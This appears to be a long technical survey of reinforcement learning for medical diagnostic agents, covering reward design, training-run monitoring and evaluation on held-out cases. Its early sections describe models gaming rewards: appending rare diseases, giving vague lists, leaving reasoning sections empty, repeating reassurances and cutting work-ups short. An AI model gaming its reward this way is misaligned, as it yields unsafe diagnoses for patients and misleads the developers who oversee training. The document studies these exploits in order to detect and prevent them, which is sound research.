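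Appending a rare disease occasionally earns reward because a few training cases have a rare diagnosis. A correct disease in fifth place earns only about 0.005 under the rank-sensitive reward (with τ at 0.8), but GRPO's rescaling turns that into an advantage of +1.73 if the other three attempts miss the diagnosis and nothing else separates them. When all four attempts get the case right and only one adds an extra entry, the entry lowers that attempt's reward by less than 0.004, which rescaling turns into an advantage of −1.73. The habit can therefore spread while the agent still fails most cases, because a lucky hit is then often the only success in its group.

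Hua and colleagues responded by adding a penalty. The judge now flags a list if any entry clearly contradicts the reference diagnosis, names a disease that doesn't exist, or is too vague. A flagged list loses its credit for the right diagnosis and a further 0.3. A list with the right disease first and an impossible one last therefore scores −0.3, while a list of plausible but wrong diseases scores 0. Well-chosen tests can add 0.1 to either score. The penalty is a strong deterrent, but it also greatly lowers the score of a good list that the judge flags by mistake.

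The judge detects vague entries by comparing each one with diagnoses that the original pathologists considered and ruled out. For a patient with appendicitis, these negative anchors might be gastroenteritis, diverticulitis and ectopic pregnancy. "Acute abdominal condition" fits all three, so the judge rejects it, while "appendicitis" fits none.

The repair has three gaps. Only 384 of the 959 training cases come with a list of anchors, so the check can't be applied to the other 60%. It also depends on which anchors the pathologists listed. If they listed ectopic pregnancy, kidney stone and ovarian torsion, "inflammation of the bowel" would fit none of them and could pass. Finally, the judge's prompt contains the reference diagnosis, the anchors and the agent's list, but no description of the patient. If the patient is a woman with lung cancer, the judge can't use her sex to rule out prostate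 cancer.

Hua and colleagues give no counts of either exploit before or after the repair, and they didn't train a version without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown. One of their published examples suggests that the repair is incomplete. A 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma. The trained agent's first list of ten diagnoses didn't include Kaposi sarcoma, and eight of the entries began with "metastatic". One was "metastatic tumor", which is very vague, and another was "metastatic lipoma", which is close to a contradiction because a lipoma is a benign lump of fat.

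The agent then asked for "PCR" without saying what the test should look for, got back a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and used it to make the right diagnosis. Hua and colleagues have a second check that penalizes test requests as broad as "molecular testing", but it evidently hadn't stopped vague orders like this one.

### Empty reasoning and repeated tests

A model can also exploit the required answer format. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) used multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked section and the letter of its answer in another, but the basic reward depended on the answer.

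They address two exploits that they credit to an earlier project, Med-RLVR. In the first, the model puts only the answer in its reasoning section. For example, when a model was asked about a man with itchy, watery eyes, its reasoning section was a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. In the second, the model reasons outside the marked section. This seems closer to a formatting error than to cheating, since a reader can still check the reasoning.

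Their repair subtracts two penalties from the reward. One applies when the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", as measured by a model that compares the meanings of sentences. The other applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. The penalties are fairly mild, so the reward still does little to encourage a model that can guess well to write out its reasoning. A correct answer with empty reasoning and a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and keeps 0.6, whereas a carefully reasoned wrong answer gets 0.

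The table compares two 3-billion-parameter models with and without the penalties, on 200 questions from each source.

| Model and questions | Exploit rate without penalties | Exploit rate with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, same source as training | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, new source | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same source as training | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
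| Llama, new source | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen's behaviour, but Llama got slightly worse on both measures when tested on new questions. The exploit rates also come from the same detectors that set the penalties, so a model that learned to fill the section with empty sentences in different words would be counted as no longer exploiting the reward. Language models may not be much help as an independent check either. When GPT-4o and a small medical model scored answers to 50 questions for reward hacking, their scores had zero correlation for the model trained with penalties and a slightly negative correlation for the model trained without them.

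An agent that orders tests can pad its work with steps that add nothing, much as a model can pad its reasoning with empty text. A program that tells tests apart only by their names could count "CBC" and "full blood count" as two different tests. Hsu and colleagues use a deduction for renamed tests to discourage this kind of padding, and the padding penalty in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* is meant to do the same for empty text. The deduction works only if the program recognises that both names mean the same test, and it can't catch a test that is new but pointless.

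A clinician can catch both. In Hsu and colleagues' blinded review, a clinician judged 49% of the untrained model's tests redundant, compared with 36% for o3-mini and 18% for the model trained by imitation. A developer could repeat this review during reinforcement learning and treat a rise above the imitation model's 18% as a warning.

### Good manners and dangerous advice

When a reward combines several qualities, a high score on one can make up for a serious failure on another. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to interview simulated patients. A language model scores every turn on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, information gathering and empathy. Suppose a turn gives dangerous advice and gets −2 for safety, but 4 out of 5 for everything else. With the published weights, it still gets a good average score, 0.61 on a scale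 from −1 to 1.

They therefore added a veto. A negative safety score makes the reward for the whole turn −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy makes it −0.75. On 500 test cases, 0.8% of responses violated safety with the veto and 1.8% without it. That is roughly four responses against nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluator that supplied the training reward also counted the violations, and its scores correlated only weakly with physicians' scores (a rank correlation of about 0.24 on a sample of 40 cases).

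The veto also doesn't stop an agent from earning easy credit for softer qualities such as empathy. The evaluator scores empathy on every turn, so an agent could repeat the same reassuring sentence and be rewarded each time. On MAQuE, a benchmark of simulated consultations, training raised the agent's empathy score from 43 to 94, but clarity only from 66 to 70 and coverage of the relevant information from 34 to 39. Such an uneven gain is a good reason to read the conversations, but it isn't proof of an exploit, since five lay annotators also preferred the agent's empathy to that of four other models. Scoring empathy once per conversation would remove the incentive to repeat reassurances.

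### Cutting the work-up short

Omissions are harder to notice than padding because they look like efficiency. Murphy and Saenz studied them in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using three synthetic tasks for which a program can calculate the best possible policy.

| Task | Findings the agent can ask about | Possible decisions | What the agent can't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
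| Reviewing a request to refill a prescription | 12 | 5 | How serious the medication risk is |
| Assessing acute chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 | How serious the condition is |
| Choosing the intensity of a blood thinner | 6 | 3 | The risks of clotting and bleeding |

The agent, a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, starts with almost no information. It asks about one finding at a time, and the simulator truthfully answers whether it is present. When the agent makes its decision, it receives

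reward = utility of the decision − 0.03 × number of questions

A decision worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Since the program has access to every probability in the simulator, it can compute which question to ask next and when to stop. In the acute-pain task, the best policy asks 3.9 questions on average.

Training on this reward alone raised the agent's average score on acute pain from 0.251 to 0.285, but its average score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The average number of questions it asked also fell, from 2.5 to 1.8. In one high-risk case, a patient with abdominal pain needs emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions, starts the treatment and earns 0.83. In its most common run, the trained agent asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment and earned 0.17.

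The average hides this because only two of the 60 test cases are high-risk. The wrong decision lowers utility by 0.75, before the penalty for questions, so making it in both cases lowers the average by only 0.025. Asking three fewer questions per patient raises the average by 0.09.

Murphy and Saenz treat this as an exploit of the reward, but the reward doesn't fully explain it, because the policy that maximises that reward still asks nearly four questions. The agent had settled on a policy that asks fewer questions and scores better than its starting point but worse than the best policy. In a training log this looks much like reward hacking, since the score rises while the work-up gets worse, but the remedy may be to help the agent find the better policy instead of changing the reward.

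#### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Their main remedy adds training credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. If there are only two possible conditions and an answer raises the probability of an emergency from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, a reduction of 0.368. With a weight of 0.2, the credit is about 0.07, more than the 0.03 penalty for asking the question. Asking it again adds no credit and incurs another 0.03 penalty.

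The program adds these credits to the reward for the whole run, so the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end. This gives the agent an incentive to finish better informed, but GRPO still gives every question in the run the same advantage.

The results below use the original reward, without the credit. In the table, "support" is the share of cases in which at least one of twelve attempts comes within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. The first row is the untrained model, and the next two "reward" rows are averages over three training runs.

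| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Support on moderate cases | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Outcome reward plus credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| The same, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

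The credit helped most clearly on the 35 moderate cases, where support rose from 0.38 to 0.67, but a t-test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.09 because there were only three runs per method. The ranges for average reward overlap. The credit also failed to restore a full work-up. The agent still asked about half as many questions as the best policy, and only 1.1 to 1.5 on the high-risk cases.

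The high-risk figures are based on only two patients. After training, one of the three outcome-only runs could no longer handle the one emergency that the untrained model could, while all the runs with credit still could. This illustrates what can go wrong, but two patients are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

Training the agent separately to ask and to decide made it able to diagnose both emergencies at step 40, but Murphy and Saenz chose that step by looking at the test cases. Twenty steps later, the agent had lost the ability to diagnose one of them. It had also become far too thorough with harmless cases, where support fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

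#### When the same repair fails

The right weight for the credit was different in the blood-thinner task, where the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The agent asked 1.2 questions with a weight of 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2. A useful question in this task removes about 0.33 nats of uncertainty, so the credit offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking it once the weight exceeds roughly 0.09. This rule is useful but requires exact probabilities for the hidden condition, which a developer working from hospital records doesn't have. With the best-calibrated weight, the average reward was −0.036, lower than the −0.012 without any credit.

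The same task shows that a good result in one risk group can be misleading. Patients at high risk of clots did best with the weight of 0.03, at which the agent decided after a single question 93% of the time. It had learned to treat aggressively on little information, which helps patients who are likely to clot but endangers those who are likely to bleed.

In the prescription task, the agent first learned a careful procedure by imitation. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its reward on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. The uncertainty credit preserved the reward on high-risk cases at an early checkpoint (0.205), but that reward fell to 0.043 by the end of training. Support on high-risk cases stayed at 1.00 because at least one attempt in twelve still succeeded. Support is a poor measure of safety because a patient gets only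 one attempt.

Murphy and Saenz also tried to repair a model whose imitation data had contained too few emergencies. They kept 30% of the high-risk examples and tested on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. After imitation, the agent could reach a near-best result in all 14 but usually did badly, with an average reward of −0.285. Reinforcement learning with the credit raised this to 0.092, but the agent could now reach a near-best result in only two of the 14. It had learned to avoid the worst outcomes without learning the right procedure. When the imitation data contained no high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reward. Adding the missing cases to the imitation data is a more direct remedy.

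These results come from one small model and invented patients who always give clear yes-or-no answers. Murphy and Saenz set the utilities by hand without having clinicians validate them, and each result except the main comparison on acute pain comes from a single training run. The experiment is good evidence that a rising average can hide a worse work-up, but it provides only weak evidence about which fix would work in a hospital.

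### Monitoring a training run

Nobody has tested a complete monitoring procedure for diagnostic agents. The steps below combine the checks that would have exposed the problems described here.

Developers can test the reward before training by writing a few runs by hand for the same patient and scoring them: a careful correct run, a lucky guess, a vague answer, a correct answer with ten extra diseases, and a well-researched wrong diagnosis. If the resulting order would surprise a doctor, the formula needs fixing before training starts. This test takes an afternoon, and it would have revealed that the published Deep-DxSearch weights can score a wrong diagnosis above a right one. Developers can also sample a dozen runs from the starting model for each high-risk case. If none of the runs for a case is acceptable, the model needs better examples before reinforcement learning.

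**2. Cases for monitoring.** The cases set aside for monitoring should include far more high-risk patients than a random sample would. Each check needs about 80 high-risk cases to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% with reasonable reliability. If only 2 in 60 patients are high-risk, a random sample would need about 2,400 patients to include that many. The final test cases should be kept separate, because using them to choose the best checkpoint makes the result look better than it is.

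**3. Log behaviour as well as reward.** Record each quantity for the starting model too, since most of them mean little without a baseline.

| What to log | Warning sign | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of diseases in each list | It climbs towards the limit | The agent is covering every possibility |
| How often each disease appears in the lists and in the references | A disease is in 30% of lists but 0.2% of references | The agent appends it to every case |
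| How often an answer matches another patient's reference | The rate rises | Answers have become vague |
| Questions and tests per case, including repeats | The number changes sharply without better diagnoses | The agent is stopping early or padding |
| Each part of the reward separately | One part supplies nearly all of the gain | That part is easy to exploit |
| Results for each risk group | One group gets worse while the average rises | Common cases are hiding rare failures |
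| Verdicts from a second judge | The gap between the judges widens | The agent has adapted to the training judge |

The third row is a quick test for vagueness that doesn't need negative anchors. The program takes the agent's answer for one patient and has the judge compare it with the reference diagnosis of another patient chosen at random. "Appendicitis" will rarely match, but "acute abdominal condition" will match much more often. The test won't detect an answer that is only slightly too broad.

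**4. The next step is to read the most important runs.** The first to read are those that were the only success in their group, because a judge's mistake does the most damage there. After those come cases on which the two judges disagree, high-risk cases whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and a few chosen at random in case the exploit is one that nobody thought to measure. Murphy and Saenz's audit provides useful labels for behavior to look for: deciding without asking anything, deciding after one question, acting before the necessary findings are available, escalating without evidence, hiding behind an intermediate decision, and asking far more than the case requires.

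**5. Training should have a stopping rule set in advance.** A reasonable rule is to stop if high-risk results fall below those of the starting model by more than chance would explain, or if the training reward rises over two consecutive checks while the second judge's scores do not improve. Murphy and Saenz saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, which was often enough to show gains in high-risk performance appearing and then disappearing.

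**6. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint.** A penalty added late may have no effect under GRPO. If all four attempts append the same rare disease, all four lose 0.3, so the differences between their rewards stay the same, and so do their advantages. The penalty can only work if some attempts don't append the disease, so training should restart from an earlier checkpoint where some still didn't. At least one exploit detector should also be left out of the new reward. Otherwise, a falling exploit rate could just mean that the agent has learned to avoid the detector.

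## Measuring diagnostic accuracy on held-out cases

To test a finished agent, developers run it on held-out cases, meaning cases not used in training, and count how many it diagnoses correctly. The result depends heavily on how they count. Published accuracy figures for the 14-billion-parameter DiagAgent alone range from 26% to 93%.

### Who judges the answers

Hua and colleagues included DiagAgent in their test of pathology agents and had three language models judge every answer. The table gives the share of 110 English cases in which the first list of diseases included the correct one.

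| Agent | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Qwen2.5-Max as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiagAgent-14B | 65.5% | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a general model | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 56.4% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| Hua and colleagues' trained 7B agent | 60.9% | 68.8% | 56.4% |

With GPT-5 as the judge, DiagAgent lost 21 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost two, so GPT-5 isn't just uniformly stricter. DiagAgent came first of nine models with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and seventh with GPT-5. Its scores had a similar spread on the 276 Chinese cases (65.9%, 60.9% and 49.3%), so the small size of the English set doesn't explain the disagreement. The judges' scores for its final diagnosis on the English cases were much closer, at 36.4%, 30.0% and 32.7%. A list of diagnoses gives a lenient judge several chances to accept one that is nearly right, which may explain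 the difference.

An agent can also learn to give answers that suit the particular judge that supplied its reward. Zhan and colleagues used the same scoring procedure for training and testing, which keeps the definition of a correct answer consistent but can't expose this problem. Qiu and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and tested with GPT-4o. Hua and colleagues also tested with new judges, although one of them, Qwen2.5-Max, belongs to the same family as their training judge, Qwen2.5-32B. On the English cases, their trained agent beat the untrained Qwen2.5-32B by 25 points with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, and by 18 and 15 points with the other two. On the Chinese cases, the gain was 14 points with Qwen2.5-Max and 15 and 13 points with the others, so the results don't consistently suggest adaptation to a family of judges.

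An average over judges would hide all of this, so it's better to publish each judge's score separately.

### Reading a file or running the work-up

DiagBench, Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, tests the same agent in two ways. In the single-step test, the agent receives the opening history and the results of the reference work-up, then gives a diagnosis. In the full test, it starts with only the opening history, orders its own tests from the DiagGym simulator and decides when to stop.

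| Source of the cases | Diagnosis from recorded results | Full work-up in the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-IV, which also supplied the training cases | 87.9% | 62.7% |
| Three outside sources | 92.6% | 63.8% |

The single-step evaluation leaves out most of the task's difficulty. A language model that had been given the diagnosis had already picked the most informative tests, so the agent only had to interpret the results. The evaluation is still useful to a hospital that wants a second opinion on a complete file.

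The 29-point gap on outside cases has at least two possible causes, which we can't separate using these results. The agent may order the wrong tests or stop too early, or the simulator, DiagGym, may return poor results. DiagGym may handle outpatients badly because it was trained on emergency and intensive-care data. But it also has access to the diagnosis, and DiagAgent practiced in it, both of which should raise the score. We therefore don't know whether 63.8% is too high or too low for real patients.

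DiagAgent did better on the outside cases than on those from MIMIC-IV, so outside cases aren't necessarily harder. A third of the outside cases are computer-generated patients from DDXPlus. The instructions for building the reference work-ups allowed only laboratory, microbiology and radiology tests, so a disease that doctors confirm by endoscopy or biopsy is hard to represent well.

DiagAgent's advantage over other models shrank outside MIMIC-IV. In the full test, it led its nearest competitor by 11 points on MIMIC-IV cases and by 3.7 on outside cases, where Claude Sonnet 4 reached 60.1%. Hua and colleagues tested it in pathology and supplied results in a different way. There it ranked seventh of nine on the final diagnosis, at 36.9% averaged over the judges. This is a severe test because pathology is far from DiagAgent's training data, but it shows that a model that ranks first in its own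 simulator may not do so in another.

### Right for adequate reasons

A correct diagnosis may be a lucky guess. When Zhan and colleagues require at least half the test evidence as well as a correct diagnosis, TrustMed-RL drops from 37.1% to 32.5% and GPT-4o drops from 37.9% to 25.7%, which puts TrustMed-RL ahead.

The condition favours an agent whose reward grew with the number of reports it obtained. It also treats all tests as equally necessary, so a doctor who made the diagnosis from one decisive biopsy and skipped three routine tests would fail. The formula counts 48 of the 2,500 cases as failures whatever the agent does, because they have no test records. The measure is best at identifying models that guess, such as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, whose score drops from 16.3% to 6.6%.

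Reading the runs is slower than judging them automatically, but more informative. Two senior physicians rated 200 runs that the automatic judge had accepted, scoring how the agent interpreted findings, how it used new evidence, and whether it had actually received the findings it cited. All three scores were at least 4 out of 5 in 67% of the runs. If that share holds for all accepted runs, about a quarter of all cases (67% of the 37.1% accepted) ended in an accepted diagnosis supported by good reasoning. The physicians saw no rejected runs, so we can't estimate from their review how often the judge rejected a good one.

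Measured accuracy also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each case. On the cases that Zhan and colleagues classify as solvable, TrustMed-RL was right in 41.7% of runs, but it was right at least once in three runs for 61.9% of cases. The higher figure is useful to developers because it indicates what further training might bring out. The lower figure is the accuracy a patient would get, unless someone can tell which of the three answers to trust.

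### Criteria written by physicians

Accuracy ignores everything the agent did on the way to its answer. For 399 of the DiagBench cases, physicians wrote 3,318 criteria, about eight per case, for what a good work-up should include. Two physicians wrote the criteria for each case, a third reviewed them, and a fourth gave each a weight from 0 (uninformative) to 10 (essential). The score for a case is

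rubric score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The ruptured ectopic pregnancy shows what this adds. Suppose the criteria are a pregnancy test (weight 8), a pelvic ultrasound (8), emergency resuscitation (10) and a call to the surgeons (10). DiagAgent did the first two and made the right diagnosis, so its accuracy on this case is 100%. Its rubric score would be 16/36, or 44%. (These weights are invented.)

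DiagAgent averaged 32.9% on the MIMIC-IV cases and 50.3% on the outside cases, compared with 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the outside cases. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low absolute scores to criteria about treatment, which the agent never learned. GPT-4o judges whether a run meets each criterion, and its judgments matched the majority of three physicians on 96 of 100 sampled decisions.

DiagAgent's lead warrants some caution. No criterion has a negative weight, so an unnecessary test lowers the score only if a physician wrote a criterion against it. This favours long work-ups, and on the MIMIC-IV cases DiagAgent took 6.7 turns on average, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-v3. The physicians also saw the reference work-up while writing the criteria. If the criteria follow it closely, the rubric partly measures agreement with the recorded tests, which DiagAgent was also rewarded for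 in training. Criteria from physicians who saw only the opening history would be more independent, though they might miss what turned out to matter.

### Comparison with current general models

Many papers compare a diagnostic agent with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, as Zheng and colleagues did for Deep-DxSearch. Beating either model is weak evidence that a hospital would do better with the specialised agent than with a current general model. Hsu and colleagues include a newer model in their comparison, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

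| Model | MedR-Bench | 300 rare-disease cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 81% | 82% |
| 8B model, untrained | 51% | 46% |
| 8B model after imitation | 74% | 69% |
| 27B model, untrained* | 46% | 45% |
| 27B model after imitation and reinforcement learning* | 77% | 73% |

*These models could order only one test per turn.

GPT-5.4 scored four points higher than the trained 27-billion-parameter agent on one set and nine points higher on the other. Hsu and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.4 could order several tests in each of its eight turns and the agent could order only one. The 8-billion-parameter model worked under the same rules as GPT-5.4 and scored seven and thirteen points lower.

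The gap was larger in TrustMed-RL's environment, where GPT-5 diagnosed 54.2% of cases correctly and the trained agent 37.1%. GPT-5 still led by 11 points when half the evidence was required. OpenAI has released newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family that Zhan and colleagues used to prepare their cases, so the gap to the best general model is probably wider now.

Special training clearly makes a small model much better. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company may care more about this improvement than about the last few points of accuracy. Training also changes which tests a model orders. Of the tests that the 27-billion-parameter agent ordered on MedR-Bench, 65% appeared in the case report, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. Some of that difference comes from the limit of one test per turn and from a reward for ordering documented tests.

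None of the four groups applied its training to a frontier model. GPT-5.4 might improve with such training, or it might already have most of the skills the training teaches.

### Cases that a model may have read before

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, which probably include many published case reports. If a test case comes from one of these reports, the model may reproduce the diagnosis from its training text instead of inferring it from the case, a problem developers call contamination.

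Zhan and colleagues take their test cases from PubMed Central. Because the agent can search the medical literature, they block each case's source article from the search results to keep the agent from looking up the diagnosis there. Blocking the article doesn't remove anything a model learned before the test. They also had a language model rewrite each report as a set of separate facts, which should make word-for-word recall harder, but an unusual combination of findings can still identify a patient.

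Qiu and colleagues instead took their published cases only from reports that appeared after January 2025. DiagAgent's base model, Qwen2.5, dates from September 2024, so its training data can't include them. Some of the newer models in the comparison could have been trained on these reports, but that would raise those models' scores, so it can't explain DiagAgent's lead.

Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the training set for overlap with the test set. This check can show that the trained agent didn't practise on the test cases, but not whether GPT-5.4 had seen them in its own training. Their results suggest this is worth investigating. Under the interface that GPT-5.4 used, every other model scored two to eight points lower on the rare diseases than on MedR-Bench, while GPT-5.4 scored one point higher. Either broad medical knowledge or memory of the published reports would explain this.

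A simple way to check whether a model was trained on the test cases would be to compare its accuracy on reports published before and after its training data ends. Another is to ask for a diagnosis from the opening history alone. If the patient's symptoms fit a dozen common diseases and the model confidently names a very rare one, it was probably trained on the case.

### How much could be chance

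An accuracy measured on a sample of patients would come out differently on another sample. If an agent is right in a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Test set | Cases | Margin when accuracy is near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hua and colleagues, English | 110 | ±9.3 points |
| Hsu and colleagues, rare diseases | 300 | ±5.7 points |
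| DiagBench, MIMIC-IV | 750 | ±3.6 points |
| TrustMed-RL | 2,500 | ±2.0 points |

On 110 cases, most of the differences between neighbouring models mean nothing.

The margin of error on the difference between two agents shrinks when both take the same test, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose two agents are both right or both wrong on 250 of 300 cases, and that of the other 50, the first alone is right on 32 and the second alone on 18. The first leads by 4.7 points. If the agents had been tested on separate groups of patients, that lead would be only 1.2 or 1.3 times its standard error. Comparing them case by case gives (32 − 18)/√50, or about 2, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Papers would need to publish results for each case for readers to make this comparison.

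Published intervals can be too narrow. Hua and colleagues report 64.8% for their trained agent on the first list, with an interval from 61.1% to 67.0%. That interval is about six points wide, but with 386 patients it should be around nine. The published width is close to what one gets by treating the 1,158 verdicts as if each came from a different patient. But each patient has three verdicts, and judges reading the same answer mostly give the same verdict.

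These margins don't account for chance differences between training runs. Zhan and colleagues trained each main version of their 8-billion-parameter agent three times, which is expensive but helps show whether a good result came from the method or from chance.

### Common, rare and dangerous diseases

A single average also depends on the mix of diseases. TrustMed-RL's cases all come from a rare-disease collection, and so do none of the patients whom a family doctor mostly sees. Take two imaginary agents:

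| | Common diseases | Rare diseases | Test set, half rare | Clinic, 5% rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 78% |
| Agent B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 69.5% |

Agent B scores higher on the benchmark, but agent A would make fewer errors in the clinic. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy separately for common and rare diseases, which lets each hospital calculate the average accuracy for its own mix of patients.

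Even that isn't enough to choose between A and B, because it doesn't account for which errors do harm. The main results tables in all four papers combine results for urgent and harmless diseases, so a few missed emergencies would barely change the reported figures.

A final test therefore needs extra cases of dangerous diseases, just as monitoring does. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 5% of ectopic pregnancies, developers would need 59 such cases with no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and more cases if the agent missed one. A benchmark that covered twenty dangerous diseases to this standard would need about 1,200 cases of those diseases alone.

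### Does the agent know when it is unsure?

A doctor can work with an agent that is right 60% of the time if it indicates which of its diagnoses are right. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the diagnoses it states with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose an agent outputs 90% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, then outputs 50% in another 100 and is right in 40. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points. Researchers call the average gap, weighted by the number of cases, the expected calibration error. Here it is 20 points.

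The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. If a disease has probability *p* and the agent states *q*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. For the breathless patient with a 60% chance of a heart-failure label, a stated confidence of 100% costs 0.40 on average and an honest 60% costs 0.24. A test that only counts right answers gives both agents the same score.

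The numbers needed are mostly missing for the trained agents. Hsu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent outputs a diagnosis and a status ("continue" or "done") but no probability. TrustMed-RL's agent can hand over a case it classifies as beyond its knowledge, but the main results tables don't include how often it did so correctly.

Repeating the run could be a rough substitute. TrustMed-RL's figures for one run and for the best of three imply that the agent got at least 30% of the solvable cases right in some runs and wrong in others. If three runs give three different diagnoses, a doctor has good reason to distrust all of them. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

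### Reading one results table

Zhan and colleagues report that TrustMed-RL outperformed every open-weight model they tested (models anyone can download) and scored 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o when evidence was required. Both claims match their table. The most useful rows are below, with all figures given as percentages of 2,500 cases.

| Model | Correct | Correct in every detail | Correct, with half the evidence | Both conditions |
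| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 14.3 |
| TrustMed-RL, 8B | 37.1 ± 1.1 | 15.3 | 32.5 | 13.5 |
| HealthGPT-Pro, 27B | 34.5 ± 0.7 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 12.7 |
| The 8B model after imitation only | 24.7 | 9.0 | 18.8 | 6.9 |
| The 8B model, untrained | 16.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

The bottom rows of the table compare the same model before and after training. Imitation added 8 points and reinforcement learning another 12. Both gains appear in every column and are far larger than chance would produce on 2,500 cases, so the training worked, at least in this environment.

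TrustMed-RL's lead over HealthGPT-Pro is less certain. The "±" figures show how much the score varied between evaluation runs on the same cases, so they leave out the uncertainty from which cases happened to be in the test. Including that, the lead is 2.6 points with a margin of error of about 2.7, though a case-by-case comparison might narrow the margin. In the second column, HealthGPT-Pro leads by 2.8 points with a margin of about 2.1, so the evidence that TrustMed-RL gets more details wrong is stronger than the evidence that it gets more diagnoses right.

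GPT-4o matches TrustMed-RL on plain accuracy, falls well behind when evidence is required, and matches it again when the answer must also be right in every detail. The 6.8-point difference comes from the metric that most resembles TrustMed-RL's reward.

An answer counts as correct if it includes every condition in the reference diagnosis, even if it also lists other diseases. The training reward was stricter and gave nothing for a single correct diagnosis accompanied by an unrelated one. The looser definition probably inflates GPT-5's score more than the trained agent's. On a separate precision score, which penalises extra diseases, GPT-5 gets 42.9 and TrustMed-RL gets 31.8, a gap of 11 points compared with 17 on accuracy.

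The last thing to check is whether the gains hold elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues ran the models on three outside sets of simulated consultations.

| Model | AgentClinic-MedQA (exam cases) | AgentClinic-NEJM (journal image cases) | MTMedDialog (doctor-patient dialogues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrustMed-RL, 8B | 62.2 ± 2.1 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 48.7 ± 1.4 |
| HealthGPT-Pro, 27B | 73.0 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 3.4 | 39.5 ± 48.9 |
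| The 8B model, untrained | 53.6 ± 1.6 | 21.4 ± 2.5 | 40.7 ± 49.1 |

Unlike the figures around it, the "±48.9" describes the spread between individual cases, not the uncertainty of the average. It matches the standard deviation of yes-or-no results when 39.5% are "yes", which is √(0.395 × 0.605), or 48.9 percentage points.

Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 5 to 9 points on these three sets, compared with 21 points in the environment it was trained in. HealthGPT-Pro scored lower than the trained model in that environment but about 10 points higher on two of the three sets.

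## Testing the agent with doctors and real patients

A held-out test ends when the agent gives its diagnosis. In a hospital, a doctor then decides whether to believe it, orders or cancels tests, and treats the patient. Developers can study these later events in four steps, each bringing the agent closer to patients.

| Step | Who acts on the agent's advice | What it can show | What it leaves open |
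| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors diagnose past cases with and without the agent | Doctors, but only on paper | Whether the advice changes doctors' answers | Whether patients would do better |
| Silent running beside live care | Nobody | How the agent copes with current patients and unfinished records | How doctors would respond to it |
| Supervised use | Doctors or patients, with somebody ready to step in | Whether people can use it, and whether harm is common | Whether it beats ordinary care |
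| Randomised trial | Clinicians or patients chosen by lot | Whether care or health improves | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

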